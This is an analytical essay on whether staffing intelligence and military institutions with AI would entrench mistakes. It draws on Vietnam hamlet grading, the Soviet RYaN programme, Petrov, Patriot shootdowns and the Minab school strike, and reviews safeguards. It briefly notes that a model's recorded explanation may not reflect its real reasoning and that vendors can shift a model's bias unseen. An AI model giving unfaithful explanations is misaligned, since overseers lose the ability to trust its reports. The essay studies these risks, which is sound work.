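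Language models may also persuade people in ways that a one-line verdict on an aircraft does not. Keenan, a retired intelligence analyst who worked at NATO and the Pentagon, argues in *Benefits and Risks of CIA Moving to AI-Assisted Intelligence Analysis* that these models make errors look more authoritative. He worries most about things that are easy to count, such as territory held or networks disrupted, because AI can track them precisely without establishing whether the war is going well. American officials mistook such counts for progress in Vietnam. His article is an opinion piece without data. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reports research on what researchers at the Wharton business school called "cognitive surrender", in which people using LLMs spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the AI's judgement even when they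 knew it was wrong.

A human in the loop can therefore give false reassurance, as Kahn (2025) warns in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. But she also gives a case where people should defer to the machine. During catapult launches from aircraft carriers, the American navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the correct angle more reliably than they can. The pilots only monitor the launch. A launch, though, is a repeated task that works or fails within seconds. An assessment of whether a bombing campaign will break an enemy's resolve may take years to prove wrong, so its readers have far less reason to defer to the machine.

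### Would people lose the skills to check AI?

An analyst who can't read the original language, or has never worked through raw reports, can check whether an AI summary is well written but not whether it is right. Sam Adams could challenge the Vietnam count because he had read the raw reports. Staff who mainly approve machine-written assessments may stop acquiring this knowledge, and the people who already have it may lose it or retire.

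There is little direct evidence that relying on AI erodes the skills of military and intelligence staff. Washington Technology reports that relying on AI for a task can erode a person's own ability to do it, and quotes Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander responsible for transformation, as saying that people who use AI more use their brains "in a different way". He wants them to stay able to criticise what it produces. But the article describes no study that followed intelligence analysts or staff officers over time. The Wharton research concerns effort, and someone who has stopped checking an AI's work may still know how to check it.

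A related worry is that staff will begin to think alike. According to an Air Force Research Laboratory paper cited in the article, LLMs reinforce dominant styles and push aside other ways of reasoning. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who contributed to the paper, thinks this could discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions. In the reviewer example, thinking alike would raise r for the human panel. Even if all five reviewers kept their jobs, they would no longer be independent if they had all used the same model to prepare their comments.

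The greatest loss of skill might come from analysts who never learn the work. Canter cites research showing that AI brings the largest efficiency gains to employees with less skill and experience, so a manager would have good reason to automate junior work first. But future senior analysts learn to recognize a doubtful source by doing junior work, so an agency that automated it could keep all its experts for a decade and still have nobody to replace them.

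The Pentagon may not notice if this happens. Washington Technology found little evidence that it is trying to keep users' skills sharp or to monitor how AI affects those skills. A former senior military official who had worked on deploying AI in combat said the urgency of deployment might be the reason. In principle, an agency could monitor skills without much difficulty by regularly asking analysts to assess some cases without AI and comparing the results from year to year.

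### Would the mistakes last longer?

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes mathematically how people and an AI model could keep each other mistaken even as contrary evidence arrives.

In their model, a group of people and one AI all try to estimate the same number, such as the strength of an enemy army. Each person keeps receiving fresh but imperfect evidence. The AI learns from what the people believe and gives each of their views a weight of λ₁, while each person gives the AI's view a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means treating the other's view as no less trustworthy than one's own. The people don't realise that the AI's view already includes theirs, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from these overconfident beliefs, and the cycle repeats. With N members in all, counting the AI, the group is certain never to settle on the truth if

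(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

The group finds the right answer below that threshold, but the threshold is low. In an office of 50 analysts, two weights of a little over 0.14 would exceed it. Above it, new evidence doesn't correct the group, because evidence accumulates at a steady rate while the double counting multiplies with every round.

An intelligence agency could create this loop by accident. Suppose its AI draws on the agency's finished reports, and analysts use the AI's summaries to write the next ones. An early mistake about enemy strength would appear in a summary, then in a new report that cites the summary. The AI would later present the mistake as something that two reports agree on. Analysts who could trace each claim to its original source could discount the repetition, but the mathematical model assumes that they do not.

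Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 AI agents that discussed four controversial questions with an AI "authority", which formed its view from theirs. On every question, the agents converged near one extreme. The agents were all copies of one small model playing people, so the result shows that the process can happen but not how often it does.

Their evidence from real users is weaker. They studied about a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what people wrote. The trend in variety turned downwards when new versions replaced old ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures suggested a loss of variety, but only two of the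 results were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary. Ideas can also become less varied without becoming false, and none of the data comes from an institution that has to make decisions.

The reviewer example suggests a simpler way for mistakes to last. Suppose a panel reviews the flawed policy once a year. If it looks at the policy afresh each time, the flaw survives three reviews 18 percent of the time with the human panel, which has a 44 percent chance of catching it at each review, and 12 percent of the time with the AI panel, which has a 50 percent chance. But the same AI systems reading much the same files might simply repeat their first verdict. The flaw would then survive all three reviews 50 percent of the time, and each review would look like new confirmation.

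People repeat their earlier judgments too, especially when they wrote the original policy. But they also change jobs, and a newcomer such as Clark Clifford can reassess the policy. A new AI model could do the same for an automated staff if it made different mistakes from the old one. Kim and colleagues found that the most accurate models make similar errors, which is a reason to doubt that it would.

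## What happened when machine judgement was relied on before?

Nobody has run an intelligence service on LLMs for long enough to see whether its mistakes last longer than those of a human-staffed one. But armed forces have used computers to assess wars, warn of attacks and pick targets since the 1960s, and some of those systems went badly wrong. The two cases closest to the argument about entrenched policy are an American programme that graded Vietnamese villages and a Soviet one meant to detect signs of nuclear war. In both, people gathered the information and a computer helped turn it into a judgement for leaders.

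### Grading villages in Vietnam

During the Vietnam War, the United States counted enemy soldiers and also tracked pacification, its effort to bring the countryside under the South Vietnamese government's control. It introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System for this purpose in January 1967. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) explains that each month the American adviser in every district graded each hamlet on its military, political, economic and social condition. Provincial staff reviewed the grades and sent them to Saigon, where a computer compiled them.

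Hamlet grades ran from A (secure) to E (more or less under communist control). Warnock (2019), who completed one of these reports as an adviser in 1972, jokes in *Bill Warnock's War Story # 6* that there was no F because failure was not an option. Belcher, in *Sensing, Territory, Population*, calls the advisers "embodied sensors" because their task was to record village life in a form that a machine could read.

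Anyone who wanted to show progress could use the totals. In late 1967, as Johnson's administration tried to reassure the public, officials cited the system when they announced that about two-thirds of South Vietnam's people lived in reasonably secure areas, weeks before the Tet Offensive began. The system was already highly controversial at the time, according to *Computing Counterinsurgency* (Feichtinger, 2022).

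The grades were better than this history suggests. The Army hired the Simulmatics Corporation to find out whether it could trust them. From August 1967 its researchers visited 40 district teams, sent Vietnamese students to interview villagers, and compared the advisers' grades with the views of villagers, hamlet chiefs and Simulmatics analysts. Pool and colleagues concluded that the system tracked trends in security reasonably reliably, but they were less sure about economic and social development. Advisers who knew Vietnamese tended to give more reliable grades. The researchers found no evidence that advisers inflated their grades or became more generous as their tours went on, which counts against the simplest version of the story, that ambitious officers exaggerated progress.

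But the study tested only whether different observers agreed, not whether they were right. An adviser, a hamlet chief and a visiting analyst could all see a quiet village and miss the communist network inside it. The hamlet grades also didn't measure whether the enemy could attack the cities, as it did at Tet. The share of people in secure hamlets fell after the offensive, so the system could record bad news. The officials who announced the totals made the larger mistake of treating a measure of rural security as a measure of who was winning.

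The system did have one flaw that could entrench an error. If a new adviser thought his predecessor had graded a hamlet too highly, he could lower the grade, but in Saigon it would look as though the hamlet had got worse. Pool and colleagues proposed that advisers put an asterisk beside such corrections. They also wanted the Army to stop superiors from demanding reasons for changed grades, and to judge advisers on candour rather than progress.

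In this first version, people made all the judgements and the computer did the arithmetic. In later versions, which the National Archives (2023) dates from 1969 onwards, advisers answered set questions and software worked out the grade. *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES)* lists a program called "Bayesian Score" among the system's software. Scholars have since found the data informative. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* reports that killings of civilians varied with each side's control of territory, as existing theories predicted, which would be unlikely if the grades were mere propaganda.

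### Watching for a nuclear first strike

The Soviet programme, RYaN, started from the assumption that the West was preparing a nuclear strike. Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB, announced it at a conference of KGB officers in May 1981 and told them they must not miss the preparations. According to the National Security Archive (2018), there was no evidence that NATO intended such a strike. RYaN was named from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", and the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* describes it as the biggest peacetime intelligence operation in Soviet history.

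KGB officers abroad looked for signs that an attack was coming. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer describe a telegram of February 1983 that gave the London station seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones, such as checking blood bank stocks and watching the heads of churches and banks. By 1986 the list had grown to 292 indicators, including some about the White House car park. The KGB created 300 positions to send in and evaluate the reports.

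The KGB also ran a computer model of the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power. The main source is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a declassified review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The model was meant to warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak relative to the United States that a pre-emptive attack might be justified. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the board as saying that the model used more than 40,000 weighted elements and that Soviet leaders were "highly dependent" on it.

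The model set American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of that. Its operators considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40, and by 1984 the figure was about 45. People had chosen all the weights, so the figure was less objective than it looked, and different weights could have made the same facts look harmless.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, called RYaN a vicious circle. Moscow required officers to report alarming information even if they doubted it, and the reports then alarmed Moscow, which asked for more. The mathematical model of lock-in described earlier has a similar loop, but in RYaN an order kept the officers' doubts out of the reports.

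Many of the indicators on the KGB's list also fitted harmless events. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Staff put on protective suits and used a new format for nuclear messages, and in the wider manoeuvres around the exercise, 16,000 American troops flew to Europe under radio silence. The list covered all of this activity. Gordievsky recalled urgent telegrams from Moscow about an alert at American bases that had not happened, and the advisory board found that Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Historians still disagree about how close this came to war.

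Some participants had doubts. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a senior KGB officer, told East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, Markus Wolf, that the indicators needed revision and that faulty ones could mislead them. Wolf wrote that the services must keep checking whether events "actually constitute a crisis or not". He also remarked dryly on Soviet computer projects that were never built, which raises doubts about how much the leaders could have depended on the model. But his service joined the collection effort in earnest the following year.

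Monthly RYaN reports continued until April 1989, by which time the superpowers were scrapping whole classes of missile. The operation had outlived its purpose, but it had not stopped Mikhail Gorbachev from pursuing disarmament, and Schaefer thinks the anxiety that RYaN increased may even have encouraged him. A bureaucracy can therefore continue a pointless routine for years after its leaders have stopped acting on it.

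The computer probably didn't cause the fear either. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates the model to 1979, when Soviet leaders were already worried. New American missiles due in Europe in late 1983 would be able to reach Soviet command posts within minutes. A CIA article quoted by the National Security Archive calls Soviet fears exaggerated but "scarcely insane". By turning those fears into a number, the model may have made them harder to dispute.

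American analysts made the opposite mistake without a computer model. In May 1984 they wrote in a special estimate that Soviet leaders did not think there was a genuine danger of imminent conflict. In June the official responsible for warning intelligence set out contrary evidence in a memo, which the CIA's director sent to President Reagan. In August the analysts repeated their conclusion in almost identical words. The advisory board thought they had defended it by "explaining away facts inconsistent with it". They did not revise it in an estimate until 1988.

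The board wanted analysts to weigh both how likely each explanation was and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. Even an analyst who thought the Soviet fear was probably propaganda would then have had to tell the president what would follow if it was real.

### When people could overrule the machine

On 26 September 1983, a few weeks before Able Archer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when its satellite system showed an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov had minutes to report, and he told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as the flare of rockets.

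Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. Ground radar showed nothing, and he knew the satellite system was new and unreliable. He later said he had been far from certain. He also thought it mattered that he had trained as an engineer, while his colleagues were career soldiers used to following orders. His superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log that night.

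Petrov may not have prevented a nuclear war, though he is often credited with it. He had no power to launch anything, and the leaders above him might also have waited for the radar. Much of the story also rests on what he said years later. The episode is still good evidence of how a person can check a machine, because Petrov had another source of information and his own idea of what an attack would look like, and neither came from the satellites.

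The crews of American Patriot batteries had much less information in Iraq in 2003. Patriot is an air-defence system that can detect, classify and fire at aircraft and missiles with very little human help. On 23 March a battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. An American F-16 pilot then fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his plane, before another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April and killed its pilot.

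The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile heading for the battery's radar. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, that the plane's identification signal had probably failed, and that the battery lacked the communications equipment to check with others. It also found that the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

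The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed out how few real threats there had been. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles. If the software had mistaken only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have produced about ten false alarms, more than the nine real missiles. A crew should doubt an alarm under those conditions even if the software is almost always right, but these crews had trained for a heavy missile attack.

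The crews could have refused to fire, as Petrov refused to confirm the alarm, but that authority was of little practical use without time or independent information. Patriot at least left investigators a clear record. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that older systems like Patriot follow fixed rules, which engineers can trace after an accident. Modern machine learning has no such rules, so investigators could find it harder to determine what went wrong in a future accident.

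### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

Most of what the public knows about Israel's use of AI to choose targets comes from anonymous soldiers and intelligence officers. The +972 investigation reported that the AI system Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Its sources put the error rate at about 10 percent, which would mean roughly 3,700 people were marked by mistake if that rate applied to the whole list. At 20 seconds per person, one officer could check the list in about 206 hours.

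The Israeli military disputes this account. It says it doesn't use AI to decide who is a militant, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. No public inquiry has tested either account, though Kahn and colleagues doubt reports that the checks lasted seconds.

The Brennan Center, drawing on investigations by The Washington Post and The New York Times, says that inaccurate AI-generated intelligence about militants informed Israeli strikes that killed scores of civilians. It also says that facial recognition errors contributed to wrongful arrests. The word "informed" doesn't specify how much the software contributed to each strike. An officer may have had other intelligence about the target, and may have accepted civilian deaths that had nothing to do with the software.

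### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives a toll of at least 175.

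The American government has said almost nothing on the record about the cause of the Iranian school strike. In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, the headquarters that ran the campaign. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States never targets civilians. In mid-October the Pentagon said the investigation was still ongoing. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites unnamed sources saying that Hegseth's advisers wanted to withhold the report until after the elections.

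A United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school in Minab was a military target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The White House responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

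The rest of the evidence about the cause comes mainly from anonymous officials, though they agree on how the mistake began. The New York Times (2026) reported that officers at Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Sources gave similar accounts to Reuters (2026) and The Washington Post (2026). The school had once been part of a neighbouring naval base. According to Just Security, satellite images show that a fence separated the two between 2013 and 2016, but the DIA still labelled the building a military target. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026) notes that the school was marked on online maps and had its own website.

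Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff had spent hours preparing target lists in past conflicts, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes. The officials said some staff relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. Nobody has published how long any person spent checking the Minab site.

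Hegseth had also cut the teams that look for risks to civilians. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the school. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and it isn't clear whether one would have caught the error. As with the Pentagon's testing office, a political decision removed this check.

CNN's sources gave a different account of the software's role, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did carry alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but senior officers bypassed the alerts for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if some staff were waiting for warnings from Maven while their superiors dismissed warnings in another part of the system. But the two problems need different remedies, because training people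 to distrust software would help with overreliance on Maven and would also make it easier to dismiss a correct alert.

The aftermath of the Minab strike is more relevant to entrenchment. DIA analysts normally assess any significant strike in detail. By early July nobody had started an assessment of this one, according to CNN's sources as relayed in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Goons' Lethal Blunder Takes Another Dark Turn*. One source said leaders feared a repeat of the previous year, when a DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities and the agency's director lost his job. An American official said instead that the independent investigation was meant to replace the assessment. CNN's sources also said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see the investigation's material, so commanders still bombing Iran could not learn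 from it.

### Which failures came from the machines?

The machines made clear errors in two of these cases. Soviet satellites reported missiles that did not exist, and Patriot's software misidentified a friendly jet as a missile. In Vietnam, the computer seems to have added up the grades correctly. No public evidence shows that Maven miscalculated anything at Minab, but a system that ranks targets without checking the age of its data can still be badly designed for the job.

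People were responsible for much of the rest. The KGB ordered its officers to report signs of war even when they didn't believe them, and American officials presented grades for hamlets as proof that they were winning. If CNN's sources are right, officers at Minab also overrode a correct warning. Responsibility for the Patriot shootdowns is harder to divide between the crews and the machine, because the crews did roughly what the Army had trained them to do.

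Some of these failures could easily have happened without computers. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency and the databases of protected sites were out of date. An intelligence officer had questioned the target, but the strike went ahead. In 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after another misidentification. Soviet leaders feared a first strike before they had much of a computer model to consult, and American analysts misread that fear without relying on one.

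Faster targeting can still make an old kind of error more common. If one in every 200 entries in a target database is out of date, a staff that approves 100 targets a day will approve an outdated one about every two days. A staff that approves 1,000 a day will approve about five outdated ones daily, even if it checks each target just as carefully. At Minab, the staff also had less time for checking.

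None of these cases tests full replacement, because people still held the posts and some of them noticed the problem. Some could pass their doubts upwards. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, and the warning memo of June 1984 went to President Reagan, although the analysts kept to their conclusion. At Minab, a doubt seems to have stopped much earlier in the process. The Los Angeles Times cites a Bloomberg report that one analyst noticed the changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

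## Could automated institutions correct mistakes faster than human ones?

An automated institution could correct some mistakes much faster than a human one, mainly those its leader already wants to correct. For example, a commander who wanted to find outdated target entries like the one at Minab could have AI agents compare every old entry in the database with recent satellite images. The agents might finish within days, while a human staff could need months. But the commander could just as easily tell the agents to skip the check, and there might be no analyst left to object.

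### Ballast

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It’s Time to Worry About DOGE’s AI Plans*, describe civil servants as "ballast that resists institutional change". A president's order often has no real effect until it changes what public servants do, and many of them outlast the president. Firing and replacing tens of thousands of people is a huge undertaking, but swapping one AI system for another, or changing the rules it follows, would be much simpler. They write that future leaders may change what government does "at the press of a button", for example by changing a single prompt so that a welfare programme favours one group over another.

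The warning that replacing staff with AI would remove a brake on sudden policy changes is also the best argument against the idea that automation entrenches policy. Staff who slow change also keep bad policies in place, as happened with the KGB's RYaN reports and the US Army's Apache drones. If Glennon is right about the power of security managers, AI agents that obeyed the president would end that power. Schneier and Sanders accept that AI could, in theory, let a new government quickly carry out what its voters wanted.

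Both arguments can be true because they concern different policies. Staff can only slow down a change that a leader wants, but when a leader believes in a failing policy, somebody else has to notice the failure and say so.

| Situation | Human staff | AI staff |
|---|---|---|
| The leader wants to end a bad policy | May keep it going for years | Can end it almost at once |
| The leader believes in a bad policy | Some people object, delay, leak or resign | Objects only if its instructions and training lead it to |
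| The leader wants to end a good policy | May slow the change | Can end it almost at once |

During the Vietnam War, in 1967, McNamara wanted independent counts of enemy forces, and an AI staff could have produced them quickly. But Westmoreland wanted the estimate to stay below 300,000. His command would have written the instructions for its own software, so automation would probably have made that limit easier to enforce.

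On this reasoning, an entrenched policy would often last about as long as the leader who believed in it. A successor who doubted it could drop it within days, so regular elections would limit the damage in a way that rule for life would not. But the successor would also learn about the world from systems the old leader had set up. If those systems had summarised events in the old policy's terms for years, the successor might never come to doubt it.

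Some mistakes also do harm that a quick reversal can't undo. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025) describes an AI tool that DOGE intended to use to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. If a safety rule were eliminated because the tool wrongly marked it as useless, a later government could restore it, but people might have died in the meantime.

### Does it help that AI has no career to protect?

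The officer who headed the counting section in Saigon thought the official figure was too low, but kept to it because he worked for Westmoreland. An AI system has no promotion to lose, so a defence minister could tell one to criticise every draft plan and get a harsh review without anyone risking their job.

The weakness in this argument is that whoever can order a model to dissent can also make it stop. That may only require deleting one line from its instructions, whereas silencing a human critic takes a transfer or a dismissal, which other people may notice.

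The company that supplies the model also has a contract to protect. Schneier and Sanders point out that AI companies are vulnerable to pressure from political leaders and have their own reasons to seek their favour. They add that these companies can change a system's bias without outsiders seeing it. A nervous supplier could make the model soften its assessments for every analyst who uses it, which would affect more reports than the one an ambitious analyst might soften.

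Human dissent is informative partly because dissenters take a personal risk. When 51 diplomats signed a dissent over Syria, the administration learned that experienced people cared enough to put their names to it. A leader learns much less from an objection from software that objects to everything. An agency could partly solve this by having the system rate how serious each objection is and later checking how often those it rated serious were right.

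### What could an agency learn from its logs?

Much of the evidence about the Vietnam count became public only through a court case in the 1980s. If AI agents had compiled the estimate, the agency could have stored every source, instruction and draft, and an inspector could have searched them for the point where the number fell.

An inspector could also rerun the work. For example, they could remove an instruction to stay below 300,000, give the same model the same reports and see what total it reached. Nobody can do this with a human staff, who remember the argument and know how it ended. The agency would have to keep the old version of the model and run it several times, since a model can give different answers to the same question. Even so, being able to rerun the work is an advantage of an automated institution, and probably its largest.

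Logs would still miss some things, such as an order that a general gave in a corridor or a question that nobody thought to ask. A model's recorded explanation may also not be the real reason for its answer. And somebody has to be free to read the logs, which was the problem with the Minab investigation's material if CNN's sources are right. Access for legislatures and courts matters because logs that only the leader's office can open offer little protection against the leader.

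### What changes when an agency replaces its model?

A new AI model could reassess an old policy, as Clark Clifford did with Vietnam policy, but only if its judgments differed from those of the model it replaced. A Harvard-led team tested how much difference the choice of model makes (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*).

The researchers collected 91 laws, executive orders and other policy documents, most of them American and most about AI. After interviewing 24 experts, they wrote checklists for five policy goals, with 31 items in all. They then gave six commercial models the same prompt, which asked for a score on every item from 0 (the document doesn't address it) to 100 (it is a central focus, with enforceable rules). The score for each goal is a weighted sum:

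Goal score = Σ (wᵢ × sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the score for item i and wᵢ is its weight. Testing requirements, for instance, make up 25 percent of the safety score, so a model that missed testing rules worth 75 points would score the law about 19 points too low on safety.

One of the documents was the AI section of the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. The last column below is calculated from the scores for all five goals, including the two not shown.

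| Model | National security | Safety and security | Civil and human rights | National security's share of all points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 55 | 19 | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 46 | 7 | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 44 | 21 | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64 | 44 | 19 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39 | 34 | 0 | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 | 59 | 19 | 5 | 55% |

All six models treated the law as mainly about national security, so an official who asked only for its subject would get the same answer from any vendor. But Gemini's score for how much the law did for safety was almost three times Grok's, so the answer to that question could depend heavily on the vendor.

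*When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split over a Biden administration rule on which countries could have access to the most powerful American AI. ChatGPT and Claude identified the rule's cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits, while Grok, given the same checklist, still read it mainly as an export control document. Across the study, Grok typically put more than 70 percent of its weight on one goal, and ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to recognise that a policy had several.

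None of this shows which model was right. The researchers compared the six models with their own system, which measures how closely passages of a document resemble the checklist but can't distinguish a law that promotes something from one that restricts it. Their prompt also included at most 35,000 characters of each document, so the commercial models may have received only the beginning of the longest laws, while the researchers' system processed the full text. That could explain some of the gap between their system and the commercial models, but not the gaps among the commercial models.

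The team used a single prompt and can't say whether the differences come from training, product design or ordinary variation between runs. They argue that the pattern is systematic because it also appeared in a check on 883 further documents, but their chart of that check includes only two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Kimi. The study is good evidence that vendors' models can emphasise different things in the same text, but weak evidence about any one model's lasting tendencies. It didn't test whether these differences would change officials' decisions.

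These results need not conflict with the earlier finding that accurate models make the same mistakes. That research used questions with one correct answer, whereas here the models were deciding what mattered in a long text. Two models could emphasise different parts of an intelligence report and still both accept the same false claim in it.

A new model could correct a blind spot or create one, and the agency might not know which had happened. When people retire one at a time, the remaining colleagues can notice what a newcomer misses, but a new model would change the whole staff's habits at once. An update from the same vendor could do this without anyone in the agency deciding to change anything. Carvão and colleagues recommend that agencies record which model and version they used, how they prompted it and how they checked the results. An agency could also run the old and new models on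 the same files for a few weeks and have people study the cases where their results differ.

Replacing a model may also be difficult. In a report on federal AI purchases, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, listed concerns that models may get worse over time and that agencies may be unable to monitor a system's performance, obtain the data rights they need or get enough vendors to compete. An agency won't know when to replace a model if it can't measure the model's performance, and it may be unable to replace the model if it lacks the rights to its own data.

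### Rules for analysts who use AI

Proposals from within American intelligence would add five safeguards to analysts' working rules. Each deals with a different failure.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence | If leaders ignore the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark what AI wrote and describe the prompts | Readers take a machine's judgement for an analyst's | The NGA labels some products, with no public test of whether readers then check them more | The label has no effect |
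| Require channels for dissent, devil's advocates and alternative analysis | Analysts accept the machine's framing of a problem | Formal dissent on Iraq reached readers of the secret estimate but did not change its conclusion | Dissent becomes a formality |
| Combine several AI models with human judgement | Everyone converges on one answer | Models differ in emphasis but share many errors | Leaders pick the answer they prefer |
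| Train analysts in AI's weaknesses | Analysts trust fluent but wrong output | In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a moderate background in AI deferred to it most | Analysts find errors but can't get them corrected |
| Keep audit logs and review mistakes afterwards | The same error happens again | After Minab, the DIA's usual assessment had not begun by July, according to CNN's sources | The review comes late or never starts |

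Nobody seems to have tested the five measures together. The labels and logs would be cheap, but they help only readers who are already inclined to doubt. Training could even do harm if too short. The requirement for dissent matters most for entrenched policy, and agencies could meet it with software, people or both.

### AI devil's advocates

A devil's advocate argues against whatever a group is about to decide, to counter groupthink, in which people suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people in this role often argue weakly because they don't believe what they say. Software might do better. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which an AI devil's advocate improved groups' predictions of risk under the right conditions.

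*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), for example, prompts a model to identify the job applicant the group currently favours, choose a strong rival and give factual reasons for preferring the rival, in no more than 75 words. The prompt tells the model to challenge the group "gently but clearly", so whoever writes the prompt decides how forceful the model is. The model also starts from the group's current favourite, the approach that did worse than random examples in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle.

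*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in a small hierarchy. The 48 participants worked in 12 groups of three seniors and one junior. The seniors could award the junior a bonus, which gave the junior a reason to agree with them. Each group made decisions, such as which employee to promote, once without AI and once with a model that posted a counterargument after about every eight messages.

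| Average rating on a 7-point scale | Without AI | With AI devil's advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the process | 5.10 | 5.55 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 5.31 | 5.89 |
| Psychological safety, everyone | 5.38 | 5.65 (not a significant change) |
| Psychological safety, juniors only | 3.67 | 4.08 (not a significant change) |

People were happier with their decisions, but the experiment didn't measure whether the decisions were better. This is worrying for a government, because a president who approves a war plan after hearing an AI's objections may feel surer of it simply because it was challenged.

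*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, with 96 people in 24 groups, that tried to protect the junior member directly. In one version, the AI produced its own counterarguments. In the other, the junior could also privately send it an objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors couldn't tell which objections came from a person. Juniors took part more under this arrangement, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. The researchers warn that such a system can obscure human dissent or lead others to discount it. In a military staff, it might protect an action officer from punishment but lead superiors to ignore the officer's warning as another automatic objection.

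If leaders ignore an AI devil's advocate, usually nothing more happens. A human adviser could go to an inspector general or resign in protest, but the software won't contact an inspector general on its own initiative and can't put pressure on leaders by resigning. An agency could require officials to reply to each objection, as the State Department does for its Dissent Channel, but the officials could have another model write the replies.

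### Asking several models

Putting the same question to models from different companies protects against the quirks of any one of them. In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sorted passages of companies' privacy policies into categories. All three agreed on 78.3 percent of the passages, and at least two agreed on 98.7 percent. According to the study, these figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, because models from different companies probably share training data and may have the same weaknesses.

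The models' disagreements could be more useful to an agency than their agreements. If its own models split as often as these did, the agency could send people the 21.7 percent of cases on which the three were not unanimous, and spare them most of the reading. It would still need to check a sample of the unanimous cases, because these would include any mistake that all three models shared. The earlier calculation of reviewers' chances showed that an independent human reviewer can add more protection than several extra models.

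A leader who doesn't want to hear the minority view can take the majority's answer. Worse, a ministry that knew how the models differed could buy the one least likely to identify the safety rules the ministry found inconvenient. Officials would then never see the disagreement, because nobody would have run the other models.

### Posts for human dissenters

In 1974, the year after Egypt's surprise attack, Israel's military intelligence service set up a department to check and contradict the assessments of its other branches, according to Al Majalla. The department's nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for "the opposite turned out to be true". Its staff have a duty to dissent, which nobody ordinarily has.

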